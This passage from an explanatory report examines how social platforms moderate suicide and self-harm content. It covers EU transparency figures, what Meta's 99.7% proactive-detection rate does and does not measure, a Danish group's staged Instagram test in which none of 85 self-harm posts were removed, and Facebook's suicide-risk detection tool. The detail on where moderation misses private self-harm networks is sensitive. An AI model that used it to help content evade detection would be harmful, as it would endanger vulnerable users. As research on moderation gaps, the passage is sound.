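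Snapchat's tiny number is just as hard to interpret, because Snapchat files nine out of ten decisions under "other". Facebook also uses that category heavily, but its self-harm decisions are probably not filed there. In the first half of 2025, before the new templates, Meta reported 147,042 removals from Facebook for suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, or about 24,500 a month. It also lowered the ranking of about 3,800 posts a month about suicide and self-injury in people's feeds. Facebook's monthly figure under the new templates is higher than these two combined.

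Meta's older report also contains some evidence about false alarms. Users made 20,069 complaints about removals in the suicide, self-injury and eating disorder category, and Meta restored 5,375 posts. Complaints succeeded much more often when Meta had only moved a post about suicide or self-injury lower in the feed. It lifted the restriction in 3,285 of 4,784 cases, or 69%. Software had made all of these decisions. Some of the posts may have come from people describing their own despair, and their friends would then have been less likely to see the posts and reply.

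Meta did not break these complaints down by language. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati notes that the harmonised reports have the same limitation, since platforms publish the numbers of moderation decisions and user reports only for the EU as a whole. Readers can therefore find out how many Danish moderators Facebook has, but not how many Danish self-harm posts it removed.

The sections on user reports are even less informative, because they cover only reports of illegal content. Posts about self-harm often break a platform's rules without breaking the law. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all recorded zero user reports of illegal content in the self-harm category. Their users surely report such posts through the ordinary reporting button, but the EU's figures leave those reports out.

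The reports also don't count offers of help. The templates record whether a platform removed a post, limited its visibility, cut off its income or suspended the user. If Instagram covers a search with a support message, as it did in six of the nine languages in the Stanford comparison, these totals leave it out, though it might matter more to someone at risk than the removal of a post.

### What a proactive rate of 99.7% means

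Meta's most reassuring figure is its proactive-detection rate. Digitalt Ansvar (2024), a Danish group that campaigns for safer digital services, quotes Meta's claim that it finds and acts on 99.7% of self-harm content before any user reports it. This sounds like recall, but the calculation is different:

proactive rate = posts Meta found first ÷ all posts Meta acted on

The bottom of the fraction leaves out posts that Meta never acted on. In this invented example, each of two languages has 10,000 posts that break the rules on self-harm:

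| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds | 9,000 | 997 |
| Users report first, and Meta removes | 27 | 3 |
| Nobody acts on | 973 | 9,000 |
| Proactive rate | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Share of all rule-breaking posts removed | 90% | 10% |

The platform could publish the same proactive rate for both languages, although it leaves nine times as many harmful posts online in language B as in language A. The rate can also rise when users report less. If speakers of language B stopped reporting posts because nobody responded, the rate for that language would reach 100%.

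The proactive rate is also different from the share of removals that software makes by itself. When software finds a post and a person decides to remove it, the post counts as proactive detection but not as an automated removal. In the EU, Facebook's software made 68% of the suicide, self-injury and eating disorder removals in the first half of 2025. Meta could make the 99.7% figure much more useful by publishing it for each language, alongside an estimate, based on a random sample, of how many harmful posts remain.

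### The Danish test on Instagram

Digitalt Ansvar tested Meta's claim directly. It created ten Instagram profiles that followed and interacted with one another, five of them with ages under 18. All were private so that nobody else would see the material. The researchers made the pictures and videos with stage effects and used no real images of self-harm.

The profiles posted in four rounds, a week apart. In the first, they posted harmless pictures with text that mentioned self-harm. Later rounds showed increasingly serious scenes, and the last combined explicit text with images of severe injury. The profiles also commented on one another's posts, often to express a wish to self-harm or to encourage it.

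Instagram removed none of the 85 posts. It sent no warnings, and it did not suggest that any of the ten users seek help.

Digitalt Ansvar ran the pictures through an existing image classifier to find out whether software could have recognised them. The classifier could not read the text or analyse the four videos.

| Round | Posts | Removed by Instagram | Pictures flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
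| 1 | 24 pictures | 0 | 0 of 24 |
| 2 | 22 pictures | 0 | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| 3 | 19 pictures | 0 | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| 4 | 16 pictures, 4 videos | 0 | 14 of 16 (88%) |

Digitalt Ansvar concluded that Instagram could find such material but did not prioritise it. The classifier's results support the claim that Instagram could find it, at least for the most explicit pictures. But the group did not report how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless pictures. A tool that recognises 88% of severe cases may still be unusable on Instagram if it also flags thousands of film stills and photos of cooking accidents.

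In a further test, the group created two profiles with a stated age of 13. At first Instagram recommended sports stars and influencers to them. After each profile followed one member of the private network, Instagram recommended all the other members. The network was artificial and the test covered only two profiles, but the result is worrying because Instagram apparently based these recommendations on connections between accounts. Such connections would lead a child to a group like this in any language, whether or not a classifier could recognise self-harm.

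According to the blog Mr Branding (2024), a Meta spokesperson replied that the company always removes harmful material of this kind and had taken down 12 million images and videos about suicide and self-harm on Instagram. The company also pointed to its new teen accounts, which have stricter content controls. Neither point explains why the 85 posts stayed up.

The test and the 99.7% figure can both be accurate. Nobody outside the network could report the posts, and Instagram did not act on them, so the figure does not count them. The private setting may also have made removal less likely, because Meta prioritizes human review of posts that are severe, likely to break its rules or spreading quickly, and these posts could not spread beyond ten accounts. The result is strong evidence about small private groups, where some real self-harm networks meet, but weaker evidence about public posts.

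The test does not isolate language as the cause, because Digitalt Ansvar did not repeat it in English or any other language and most of the evidence was in the pictures. If Instagram missed images that an off-the-shelf classifier recognised without using any text, weak detection of Danish is unlikely to be the main reason. Language could have mattered more in the first round and in the comments. To test better for a coverage gap, researchers could post the same harmless pictures from separate networks at the same time, with captions by native speakers of English, Danish and Latvian, and count removals and offers of help in each language.

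Instagram may moderate less now than it did then. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati cites a 2026 study by Digitalt Ansvar that found a 74% fall in moderation on Instagram in the EU during 2025, after Meta changed its policies. The same study found that Facebook took an average of 16.5 days after upload to find and act on content, TikTok 12 and Snapchat 18. These averages cover many kinds of harmful and illegal content. If platforms take anywhere near as long to act on self-harm posts, they will often be too late to help someone in immediate danger.

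### Studies of languages outside the EU rules

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, has studied content moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Its researchers relied largely on surveys and interviews, including interviews with moderators and people who use social media in these languages. The studies cover moderation in general, including hate speech, false information and wrongful removals, but did not measure how often platforms miss posts about suicide or self-harm.

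The study of the Maghreb helps in interpreting moderator numbers. It found that platforms gave Arabic-speaking moderators posts from other Arab countries, in dialects they did not know well. A company could truthfully report hundreds of Arabic moderators and still send a Moroccan teenager's post to someone who has never heard "bghit" used for "I want". The EU's templates would not reveal this mismatch even if they covered Arabic, because they count moderators by language, not by dialect.

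Interviews can explain why moderation fails in a way that platform statistics cannot, but they cannot show how often it fails.

### Facebook's search for people at risk

Most of these figures concern harmful posts, but Facebook's suicide-detection tool is meant to find people who may need help. The company began testing the tool in the United States in March 2017 and announced that November that it would eventually extend it everywhere except the EU. Facebook's 2018 explanation of how the tool worked is the source for the description of weighted chunks of text and friends' comments at the start of this reference.

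Facebook left the EU out of its automated suicide-risk detection because of privacy law. The EU gives special protection to health data, and software creates such data when it infers suicidal ideation from someone's posts. People in the EU had more protection from unwanted profiling, but Facebook was less likely to notice if they were at risk, although friends could still report a worrying post.

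There appears to be no public list of the languages Facebook's tool covers with an error rate for each. The phrase "worldwide except the EU" described where Facebook intended to run the tool and did not guarantee that it would recognise suicide risk in every language used there.

Meta now uses software on suicide-related posts in the EU too. In 2020, Instagram announced that it would use technology to remove obvious examples of self-harm, according to Digitalt Ansvar. By the first half of 2025, Facebook's software was removing such posts in the EU and moving posts about suicide up the queue for human review. This does not establish that Meta now uses its 2017 tool there, because software can remove a post without assessing its author's risk. Meta still makes emergency referrals, and its total of more than 19,000 in a year is its closest public measure of how many people it tries to help.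 A breakdown of referrals by country and language would be a better starting point for finding coverage gaps than the number of moderators. A language with millions of users and almost no referrals would deserve a closer look, although the local emergency services might not accept them.
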